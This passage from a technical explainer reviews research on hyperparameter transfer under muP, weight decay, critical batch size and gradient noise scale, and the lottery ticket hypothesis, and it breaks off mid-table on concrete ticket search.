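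η / √(η/λ) = √(ηλ)

Only the product of η and λ matters at this stage. When muP divides η by m, many implementations leave λ unchanged, so the product is also divided by m. *Independent* weight decay in effect multiplies λ by m, which keeps the product constant.

Suppose a small model has a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, and the large model is 16 times as wide:

| | Small model | 16 times as wide, same λ | 16 times as wide, λ × 16 |
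|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Product ηλ | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Relative update at the start (small model = 1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Relative update at equilibrium (small model = 1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

With fixed weight decay, the relative update stays at a quarter of its original size throughout training, as muP's derivation prescribes. With independent weight decay, it returns to the small model's level. Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over well with independent weight decay and poorly with fixed weight decay, confirming earlier results from several teams. If the derivation held throughout training, fixed weight decay should give better transfer.

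On this account, dividing the learning rate by m helps mainly early in training. The network in the last column starts with updates one sixteenth as large as those of the same wide network trained at η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, and the difference gradually disappears. This resembles *warmup*, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it.

The team tested this idea by removing muP's scaling and changing the warmup instead. An ordinary linear warmup gave poor transfer, even when it took up half of training. Adding a warmup factor that rose exponentially from 1/m to 1 gave good transfer, but it needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Image networks on ImageNet did not need the extra warmup. Because the team changed the proposed cause directly, this is stronger evidence than the alignment measurements alone, but it comes from fairly small language models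 and a single optimizer.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reached a seemingly different conclusion. They listed four differences between muP and a standard recipe: the embedding's learning rate, the output layer's starting variance, the normalization layers' learning rate and the attention scaling. They tested all 16 combinations on language models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

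They judged each combination by how well a simple formula predicted the loss, how much an error in the learning rate would raise the loss at larger widths, and the loss it would reach in the limit of large width. Correcting only the embedding's learning rate made the standard recipe match muP on all three. When that rate was too low, the embedding learned slowly and training became unstable, which is surprising because instability is usually a sign of a rate that is too high.

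The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because "standard" means something different in each. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard recipe divides every learning rate by the width and adjusts weight decay to keep ηλ constant. This is right for the hidden layers, but it makes the embedding's learning rate too low, by a factor of 16 when the width grows 16-fold. The more common baseline uses one learning rate for all layers and widths, which is right for the embedding but not for the hidden layers.

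The two papers differ on weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the most stable combinations transferred well without it, and that in runs with a fixed number of steps it worsened the loss they projected for very wide models. Kosson and colleagues also saw some transfer without weight decay, which they attribute to the weights growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate. Relative updates then no longer depend on the learning rate, so they end up similar across widths. Weight decay is therefore probably not the only way to equalize the updates.

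The evidence from larger models also favours a simpler recipe. Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of transformers, at 14 widths and with up to 26.8 billion parameters, to compare muP with the standard parametrization and two others, including the one behind the NTK limit. All four could transfer learning rates once each type of layer had its own scaling rule. Under muP, the best base learning rate scaled as width to the power −0.06, so it fell by only about 25% over a 128-fold increase in width. The exponent for the standard parametrization was −0.05.

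The study's best recipe for plain Adam kept the standard starting weights, left the embedding's learning rate unchanged and divided the hidden and output rates by m. With tuned constants, a 15.3-billion-parameter standard model had a lower loss than a 26.8-billion-parameter muP model. All the models had eight transformer layers and most trained without weight decay, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to other set-ups.

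This is almost the recipe that Kalra and Barkeshli obtained by repairing the embedding. Both results suggest that muP's smaller initial variance in the output layer is unnecessary, although the original theory requires it for feature learning at infinite width. Dividing by m worked well, however. When Everett and colleagues instead used the rates that would be correct without alignment, the best base rate fell steeply as the models widened.

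### Fitting a formula instead

A developer can also skip the theory, tune several small models and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted this formula:

η = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

In the formula, doubling the number of parameters, N, lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the number of training tokens, D, lowers it by about 22%. The team fitted the formula on mixture-of-experts models with up to 3 billion parameters, then trained larger ones with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For comparison, they used muP to transfer settings from a 2-billion-parameter proxy.

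The fitted formula gave better results at both sizes. After a final stage on high-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP. On a similar Chinese exam, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%, respectively. Tuning separate rates for the embedding, hidden layers, output layer and router (the part that selects the active units) barely improved the results further.

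Zhou and colleagues also did not find the growth in internal values that muP is meant to prevent. The growth appeared when they removed QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys in many newer transformers. Architectural changes may therefore have solved part of the problem that motivated muP.

However, the comparison tested more than the width rule, because the muP runs also relied on separate rules for weight decay and training length, and on a search over starting weights. Widening a model from 2 to 4 billion parameters at most doubles its width, so the width rule would change the hidden learning rates by at most a factor of two. The other rules could account for much of the gap. The result is good evidence that a fitted formula can beat a full muP-based procedure, but weaker evidence that transfer across width fails.

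### Depth, training length and batch size

The width limit keeps the number of layers fixed. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network adds up more contributions. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared ways of scaling them down:

h(next) = h + L^(−α) × F(h)

Here L is the number of layers and F is the computation in one block. Earlier work recommended α = 0.5 but argued that no value of α would make learning rates truly transfer across depth. Dey and colleagues found, however, that with α = 1, a choice they call *CompleteP*, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers. It did not stay stable with standard scaling, muP or α = 0.5. They argue that α = 0.5 partly returns the layers to the lazy regime.

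At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than muP to reach the same loss when each used its best shape. It needed 34.4% less with 179 layers, many more than most developers would choose.

Training length is harder to account for, because muP's derivation assumes a fixed number of steps, while larger models usually train for longer. In 2022 Yang and colleagues reported that settings transferred across training time in small tests, but later experiments show that longer runs need lower learning rates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines muP with a cube-root rule, under which eight times as much training would halve the peak rate. The rule's exponent of −1/3 is close to the −0.35 that Zhou and colleagues found for data, although they used a different learning-rate schedule. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues that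 developers should transfer an effective rate that combines learning rate and weight decay, which fits Kosson and colleagues' equilibrium formula.

The width limit also doesn't determine how to change the batch size. In the limit, any fixed batch is small compared with the width, but real batches contain far more tokens than a layer has units. Many teams choose the batch size separately, based partly on hardware and partly on estimates of the critical batch size.

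### The largest test and the case of repeated data

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, used muP at a much larger scale, training a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 10 trillion tokens. They kept the depth fixed and used Muon, an optimizer that normalizes each weight matrix's update as a whole.

They first trained models at four widths, with 0.6 to 30.7 billion parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens each. The same learning rate was best at all four widths, among tested values that mostly differed from their neighbours by a factor of two or three. They then trained a 10.8-billion-parameter proxy for about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates, tracked how the best rate fell as training went on, and extrapolated the trend 20-fold to 10 trillion tokens.

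A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted the best rates closely (R² = 0.95), but the points came from successive moments of the same few runs, so they are not fully independent. The large model trained without spikes in its loss and did well on benchmarks, which shows that the predicted rate of 0.000385 was usable. Another rate might have been better, but a search at full size would have taken too much compute.

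Reusing data creates a different problem. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained models with 30 to 398 million parameters for many epochs on 25 to 400 million tokens. The best weight decay rose by about 58% when the number of epochs doubled and by about 32% when the number of parameters doubled. Their fitted power laws predicted good settings for a run with 16 times the compute and outperformed several muP-based rules there.

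Yang and colleagues excluded weight decay from the settings that muP can transfer because the right amount of regularization depends on both model size and the amount of data. In single-pass training, weight decay can serve mainly to control the size of updates. With many epochs, it also has to limit overfitting, so a rule based only on width is unlikely to be enough.

### A rule that outlived its derivation

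Taking muP's derivation literally would mean keeping weight decay fixed, which preserves the relative updates the theory prescribes for wide networks, but in practice learning rates then transfer poorly. Dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by m works well, but in long runs this is partly because weight decay later cancels its effect on the size of the updates. The derivation therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the rule will still work with a new optimizer, a much larger batch or repeated data. A developer who changes one of these should first check the best learning rate at several small widths.

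## Batch size: the generalization gap and the gradient noise scale

Training steps must run one after another, but processors can share the work of a single step by each handling part of the batch. A developer with more processors can therefore train faster by using larger batches, as long as the less noisy gradients reduce the number of steps needed.

Two findings from small networks seemed to limit how large a batch could usefully be. In 2016, researchers reported that networks trained with large batches do worse on test data than those trained with small ones, a difference known as the *generalization gap*. In 2018, a team at OpenAI proposed that a simple measurement, the *gradient noise scale*, predicts the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches use more data but save few training steps.

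The generalization gap has little relevance to single-pass training of language models. Large language models do have a critical batch size, which researchers can find by training at several batch sizes. Predicting it from gradient noise takes less compute, but the prediction was wrong by orders of magnitude in the most direct check.

### Six small classifiers

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six small classifiers with Adam. They used batches of 256 examples in one set of runs and 10% of the training data in another (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They continued each run until the loss stopped improving and averaged the results over five random starts.

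| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech sounds) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 |
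| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch runs fit the training data about as well as the small-batch runs. Stopping them earlier would not have helped, because their test accuracy did not peak and then decline.

Keskar and colleagues attributed the generalization gap to *sharp minima*, where the loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly. The test loss is a slightly different function of the weights from the training loss, and at a sharp minimum this small difference can make the test loss much higher. They measured sharpness by searching a tiny region around the final weights for the highest training loss. By this measure, the large-batch minima were 9 to about 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones.

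"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima. As evidence, it reported experiments that switched networks from small to large batches at different points in training. Networks switched early ended in sharp minima with low test accuracy, while those switched late enough ended in flatter minima with good accuracy.

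Another of their experiments weakens the link between sharpness and the gap, because it indicates that a network can generalize well at a fairly sharp minimum. When they trained the four image networks on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored pictures, large-batch training came within about 1.5 points of small-batch training on two networks and did better on the other two. The large-batch minima were less sharp than before, but still at least three times as sharp as the small-batch minima in the original experiment.

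### Replies to the generalization gap

Changing the batch size changes other things too. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 195 steps with batches of 256, but only 10 with batches of 5,000. The noise in training also depends on the learning rate. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe it with a quantity approximately equal to

η N / B

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. They found that at a fixed learning rate, one intermediate batch size gives the best test accuracy. On this account, a researcher who enlarges the batch 20-fold without touching the learning rate also cuts the noise 20-fold, and may be measuring the effect of a poorly chosen learning rate.

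In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry attributed the gap to too few weight updates and eliminated it by adjusting the number of updates, according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021). Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped improving, so if Hoffer and colleagues are right, more updates can improve generalization even after the training loss has levelled off.

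In the same year, Priya Goyal and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and used warmup, and the survey reports no loss of accuracy. ImageNet is much larger than the data Keskar and colleagues used, but the test was milder in one respect, because 8,192 images are less than 1% of ImageNet.

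*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) cites a broad study by Christopher Shallue and colleagues that found no evidence of a generalization gap with properly tuned hyperparameters. The 2016 measurements by Keskar and colleagues are still valid for the settings they used, but they don't show that large batches inherently generalize worse.

Single-pass training leaves little room for a generalization gap. Each new batch consists almost entirely of text the model has never seen, so its loss on that batch, computed before the update, is effectively a test loss. Two models with the same training loss must therefore have nearly the same loss on new text of the same kind, whatever their batch sizes. A batch that is too large can still do harm, but the harm appears as slower progress in the training loss. This argument does not cover training that repeats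 its data many times, and it does not guarantee equal performance on tasks that differ from the training text.

### How noise limits the useful batch size

The gradient noise scale is derived from an estimate of how much a single training step can reduce the loss. Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all possible training examples, and g the gradient from a batch of B examples. On average g equals G, but random sampling adds noise with covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.

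McCandlish and colleagues approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic function with curvature matrix H. After a step of −ηg, the expected loss is

L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The term with η is the progress the step would make if the loss were a straight slope. The term with η² is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing η to minimize the whole expression gives the best possible improvement:

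ΔL = ΔL(max) / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Here ΔL(max) is the improvement from a noise-free gradient. Computing H for a large network is impractical. If the curvature is the same in every direction, however, H cancels out and leaves the simplified noise scale:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The gradient noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A training step with a batch one tenth the noise scale achieves about 9% of the improvement that a noise-free gradient would give. This rises to 50% when the batch equals the noise scale and to about 91% when it is ten times the noise scale.

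The trade-off for a whole run follows if the noise scale stays constant:

1. Matching the progress of one noise-free step takes 1 + B_noise/B steps with batches of B examples.
2. If S_min noise-free steps reach the target loss, the real run needs S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B) steps.
3. It processes E = B × S = S_min (B + B_noise) examples. For very small batches this approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min × B_noise.
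4. So S/S_min − 1 equals B_noise/B, and E/E_min − 1 equals B/B_noise. Their product is always 1:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Suppose it is 1 million tokens and S_min is 10,000 steps, so that E_min is 10 billion tokens:

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million tokens | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 20,000 | 20 billion |
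| 10 million tokens | 11,000 | 110 billion |

At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. Increasing the batch to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but uses 5.5 times as much data.

A researcher can find the critical batch size without any theory of noise by training at many batch sizes and fitting this curve. The theory predicts that the noise scale, which takes far less compute to measure, roughly equals the critical batch size.

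### From handwritten digits to Dota

Researchers can measure the noise scale by comparing gradients from two batch sizes. The average squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. If it is 101 for single examples and 2 for batches of 100, then tr(Σ) is 100, |G|² is 1 and the noise scale is 100. When many processors share a batch, software can get both averages with little extra computation by measuring the gradients before and after averaging them across processors.

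McCandlish and colleagues compared this estimate with critical batch sizes from full training runs. They tuned the learning rate separately at each batch size. The tasks ranged from digit recognition to Dota 2, a complex video game that an OpenAI team was training agents to play. A selection of their averages over training:

| Task | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 200 images | 900 |
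| SVHN (house numbers) classifier | 500 images | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 900 images | 2,000 |
| ImageNet classifier | 15,000 images | 30,000 |
| SVHN autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds images) | 40 images | 2 |
| Billion Word language model | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 3,000,000 frames | 300,000 |

The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size by a factor of up to 8 for the classifiers and underestimated it by a factor of 20 for the autoencoder. These errors make it a poor guide to batch size on a single task, but critical sizes differ across tasks by a factor of 75,000, so it can still distinguish tasks that can use batches of hundreds from those that can use batches of millions. For the full five-against-five game, the team measured a noise scale of 24 million frames but did not have the resources for the runs needed to find the critical size.

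The theory also predicted that the noise scale grows during training, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise stays roughly constant. The noise scale did grow, typically by a factor of ten or more. Model size was expected to affect the noise scale only through the loss, and language models with 512 to 2,048 units did have similar noise scales at equal loss.

These successes are a little surprising, because real training violates the assumptions. Actual steps were about twice as long as the step that would reduce the loss most, and the gradient oscillated instead of pointing steadily downhill. The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. Cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 raised the noise scale 16-fold, so a measurement from a badly tuned run can be misleading.

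Language-model developers nevertheless adopted the method. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) note that the report on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, mentions it. The only language models in the 2018 tests were single-layer recurrent networks that read 20 tokens at a time.

### Where the cheap estimate failed

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using a method they call *branched training*. They trained several copies of a checkpoint for 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

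In both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale, measured on checkpoints of the same models, was several orders of magnitude lower. In the 7-billion-parameter model it also followed a different course over training, so multiplying it by a constant would not correct the estimate.

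The branched test may be too lenient late in training. By then, 2 billion tokens probably lower the loss by much less than 0.01 at any batch size, so a batch size could pass while making almost no progress. The plateau of 17 million tokens is therefore uncertain, although full training runs show that batches of this size are usable.

The estimate may be too low because its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model developers use Adam. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found that Adam has a much larger critical batch size than plain gradient descent, which would produce such an underestimate. But McCandlish and colleagues had also used Adam for their language models, and the estimate was nearly right for those. The error could also come from the assumption that curvature is equal in every direction. Merrill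 and colleagues did not test which assumption failed.

### Batch warmup

If the critical batch size starts low and rises, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues tried this *batch warmup* on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. They began with 1,024 documents per batch, doubled the number after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, and stopped pretraining at 608 billion. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over a final stage of 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained two models with fixed batch sizes.

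| Documents per batch | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after final stage | Bits per byte on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| Always 1,024 | 0% | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| Always 4,096 | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The last column gives the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions after the final stage, and lower is better. The number of steps falls from about 157,000 to about 89,000.

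Batch-size warmup gave the lowest training loss, but the simplest alternative, using 4,096 documents per batch from the first step, did almost as well. It took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a loss only 0.002 higher, even though the batch was far above the measured critical size early in training. McCandlish and colleagues had predicted that varying the batch size would help modestly, improving efficiency by about 4% for an SVHN classifier.

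The small-batch run did best on task answers and the large-batch run did worst. This may be chance, since each schedule was run only once. If repeated runs gave the same result, it would be a new kind of generalization gap, between loss on ordinary text and performance on tasks.

### Growth with the amount of data

Larger models usually train on more data, so when the critical batch size rises from one model to the next, either model size or data could be responsible. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two effects using transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 3.07 billion tokens, doubling the number of parameters raised the critical batch size by only about 6%. It rose substantially with the number of tokens when they held model size at 302 million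 parameters.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached the same conclusion from about 400 models, although most of their evidence on critical batch size comes from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. The trade-off curve fitted their runs well except at very small batches. Converted to tokens, their law is

B_crit ≈ 96 × D^0.462

where D is the minimum number of tokens that reaches the target loss. For 100 billion tokens this gives about 12 million tokens per batch, and doubling the data raises it by 38%.

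Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than a small-batch run, while Bergsma and colleagues set the threshold at 100%. The curves fitted by Zhang and colleagues can also be used to calculate the critical size at the 100% threshold. For their 1.2-billion-parameter model, the curve has a minimum of 3,897 steps and a minimum of 22.2 billion tokens, and dividing the tokens by the steps gives a critical size of 5.7 million tokens. The law of Bergsma and colleagues gives 5.8 million for that amount of data. The two estimates are further apart for the 85-million-parameter model, at 1.1 million from the curve and 1.6 million from the law.

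An older result also fits the law. Bergsma and colleagues note that researchers who trained BERT on 85.2 billion tokens got no further speed-up when they raised the batch size from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. The law predicts a critical batch size between these two, at 11 to 12 million tokens.

These results support the existence of a critical batch size and the shape of the trade-off, but they contradict part of the original theory. McCandlish and colleagues expected the critical batch size to grow as the loss falls. Larger models reach a lower loss on the same data, so their critical batch size should be larger, but it barely increases with model size. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the feature-learning limit. Beyond some width, networks trained at the same batch size have nearly the same loss curve, so widening them further cannot change the critical batch size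 much.

The critical batch size is less clear for runs of trillions of tokens. Extrapolated to 2 trillion, the law of Bergsma and colleagues gives about 46 million tokens, while the OLMo measurements levelled off at 17 million. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, and the extrapolation goes far beyond the data used to fit the law. A developer planning such a run would do better to test a few batch sizes directly than to rely on either figure.

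### Very small batches

Bergsma and colleagues found that the loss gets worse when batches shrink below a certain size, whereas the trade-off curve implies that smaller batches always use data more efficiently, down to a single example. With a fixed token budget and tuned weight decay, their 610-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.563 with batches of 516,000 tokens, but 2.579 with 129,000.

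Bergsma and colleagues were unsure why, and suggested that Adam's other settings might need tuning too. They did not pursue the question, because very small batches make training slow and developers of large models are unlikely to use them. Zhang and colleagues have evidence for the suggestion. They found that raising β₂ substantially improved training with batches below 262,000 tokens. β₂ controls how many recent steps Adam uses to estimate each gradient's typical size, about 20 at the usual value of 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. With small batches, 20 steps cover very little text. Some of the apparent disadvantage of very small batches may therefore come from settings that developers chose for large ones.

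## Lottery tickets: sparse subnetworks that train alone

Researchers have long known how to *prune* a trained network, setting as many as 90% of its weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. But when they trained the same sparse network from scratch, it usually did worse. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin at MIT found that the sparse network could do as well as the full one if each remaining weight started from the random value it originally had in the full network. They called such a subnetwork a *winning ticket*, because its weights happened to start at values that trained well.

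In standard image networks at their usual learning rates, the original procedure does not find winning tickets. A modified procedure works on ImageNet classifiers with about 25 million weights, but its subnetworks start from the full network's weights after some training. Large language models can also be pruned without finding winning tickets.

### The hypothesis and the search

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, state the idea in terms of a *mask* m, a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. If θ₀ stands for the initial weights, the subnetwork starts from

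m ⊙ θ₀

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out data) at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis is that some mask with far fewer ones than there are weights lets the subnetwork reach its own lowest validation loss at step j′ ≤ j, with accuracy a′ ≥ a.

Their search method is *iterative magnitude pruning*:

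1. Train the full network from its random initial weights.
2. Remove the 20% of weights that ended up closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after 15. Getting down to 3.5% takes 15 full training runs, and training the ticket takes one more. Even if removed weights needed no computation, the 15 runs would take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.8 times as much compute as training the full network once. The procedure can show that a ticket exists, but it doesn't save compute for someone who only needs to train the network once.

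### Results on small image networks

The first test used LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 21% of its weights left, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. It still matched the full network's test accuracy with only 3.6% of the weights.

To test whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the reinitialized networks took 2.5 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss and were half a percentage point less accurate. So the pattern of connections alone could not explain the result.

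On CIFAR-10, tickets from three networks with two to six convolutional layers learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks, and the largest gain in accuracy was more than 3 percentage points. Frankle and Carbin offered an explicitly untested conjecture that gradient descent in a large network mainly finds and trains a lucky subnetwork. Large networks would then be easier to train because they contain more candidates.

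The method already worked less reliably in deeper networks. In VGG-19 (20 million weights), it found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1, and subnetworks with their original initial weights did no better than those with new ones. With learning-rate warmup over the first 10,000 steps, it did find winning tickets. In ResNet-20, it found tickets at a learning rate of 0.01, but the best reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network trained at 0.1. Warmup closed this gap at a rate of 0.03, but none of the settings tested worked at 0.1.

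### Failures in larger networks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, compared original and new random weights at both learning rates. These are their CIFAR-10 results after removing 80% of the weights in a single round:

| Network and learning rate | Full network | Subnetwork, original initial weights | Subnetwork, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 0.1 | 93.76% | 93.74% | 93.72% |
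| VGG-16, 0.01 | 92.69% | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50, 0.1 | 93.48% | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50, 0.01 | 91.06% | 90.92% | 89.71% |

The original weights helped only at the lower learning rate, and every network in the table was less accurate at that rate. Frankle and Carbin replied that initialization matters only under heavier pruning, and with warmup they found tickets in VGG-19 after removing 98.5% of the weights. But Liu and colleagues also tried removing 95% at a learning rate of 0.1, and the original weights still gave no clear advantage, so the disagreement is largely about the learning rate.

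Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, experimented on larger tasks, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a transformer that translates English into German. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights. No sparse network trained from the start, with either original or new initial weights, performed as well as networks pruned gradually during training, and the gap widened as they removed more weights. With 50% more training steps, gradual pruning removed 80% of the weights in ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.17 points.

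These failures don't refute the hypothesis, which is only that a good subnetwork exists. *Rare Gems* (2022) cites proofs of a stronger statement, that pruning a somewhat larger random network can approximate any given target network without training any weights. But the proofs don't provide a computationally efficient way to find the mask. The practical appeal of lottery tickets was that a simple method could find them in ordinary networks, and that method failed on larger tasks.

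### Resetting to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a fix called *rewinding*. They reset the remaining weights to their values at step k, early in the full network's training, rather than to their initial values.

To explain when pruning works, they measured how much the outcome of training depends on chance:

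1. They take a network at step k and make two copies.
2. They train both to the end, with the training examples in a different random order for each.
3. They mix the two sets of final weights in varying proportions: W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.
4. They find the highest error along this line and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

If the difference is less than 2 percentage points, the two solutions are *linearly mode connected*, and the network at step k is *stable*. Among the full networks tested, only LeNet was stable from the start. In the others, mixtures of the two solutions did no better than random guessing. ResNet-20 became stable after 3% of its training and ResNet-50 after 20%.

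Heavily pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, and they matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable:

| Network and data | Full network | Subnetwork, reset to initial weights | Subnetwork, new random weights | Subnetwork becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | At the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | After 0.8% of training |
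| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | After 1.6% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | After 3.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | After 5.5% |

When the team rewound the last four subnetworks to about the step where they became stable, all four reached full accuracy. The team's earlier paper, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), reported that rewinding worked for ResNet-50 with 70% of its weights removed.

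A plausible reason is that the mask comes from the end of one training run. If the retrained subnetwork happens to reach a different solution, the mask may have kept the wrong weights. *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) cites later studies consistent with this, in which the method succeeds only if the reset network would train back towards the solution that produced its mask.

Stability also explains the earlier puzzle about learning rates, because the lower rates and warmup that made the original method work also made the subnetworks stable. But stability is not enough for full accuracy. ResNet-20 subnetworks with fewer than 13.4% of the weights did not reach it from any rewinding point tested, although their error still dropped once they became stable.

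### What rewinding changes

The revised hypothesis, as *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives it, is that there is a step k, early in a training run of T steps, and a sparse mask m such that the subnetwork

m ⊙ W(k)

reaches at least the full network's accuracy within the remaining T − k steps. W(k) stands for the full network's weights at step k.

This claim is weaker than it may appear. For ResNet-50, the first 5.5% of training covers about five passes over ImageNet, or more than 6 million images. All of the network's weights train together and influence one another during this stage, so the weights left after pruning are no longer just a lucky random draw. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them *matching* subnetworks instead. The conjecture that large networks train well because they start with more lucky subnetworks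 also loses much of its support, since the method finds no such subnetworks at the start of training in larger networks.

After a small part of training, most of a network's weights are unnecessary for the rest of training. They are hard to identify at that point, because rewinding relies on the pruning mask from the end of training.

### Choosing the mask before training

Several teams tried to choose the mask without training the network first. A method called SNIP gives each weight the score

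|θ(j) · ∂L/∂θ(j)|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if weight θ(j) were zero. It then keeps the weights with the highest scores. GraSP and SynFlow use other scores that are also cheap to compute.

In 2021, Frankle and colleagues tested these methods by shuffling each mask within every layer, so that each layer kept the same number of weights but at random positions. The shuffled masks did just as well, as *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) and *Rare Gems* both report. The methods had evidently found a good proportion of weights to keep in each layer, but nothing useful about which individual weights to keep.

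Arora and Teuscher blame the scores for treating each weight separately, although the effect of removing one weight depends on which others remain. Their own method, *concrete ticket search*, chooses all the weights together. It freezes the network, gives each weight a probability of being kept, and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent until the sparse network's outputs resemble the full network's. On ResNet-20, with only 1.44% of the weights left, they report:

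| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Epochs for search and training |
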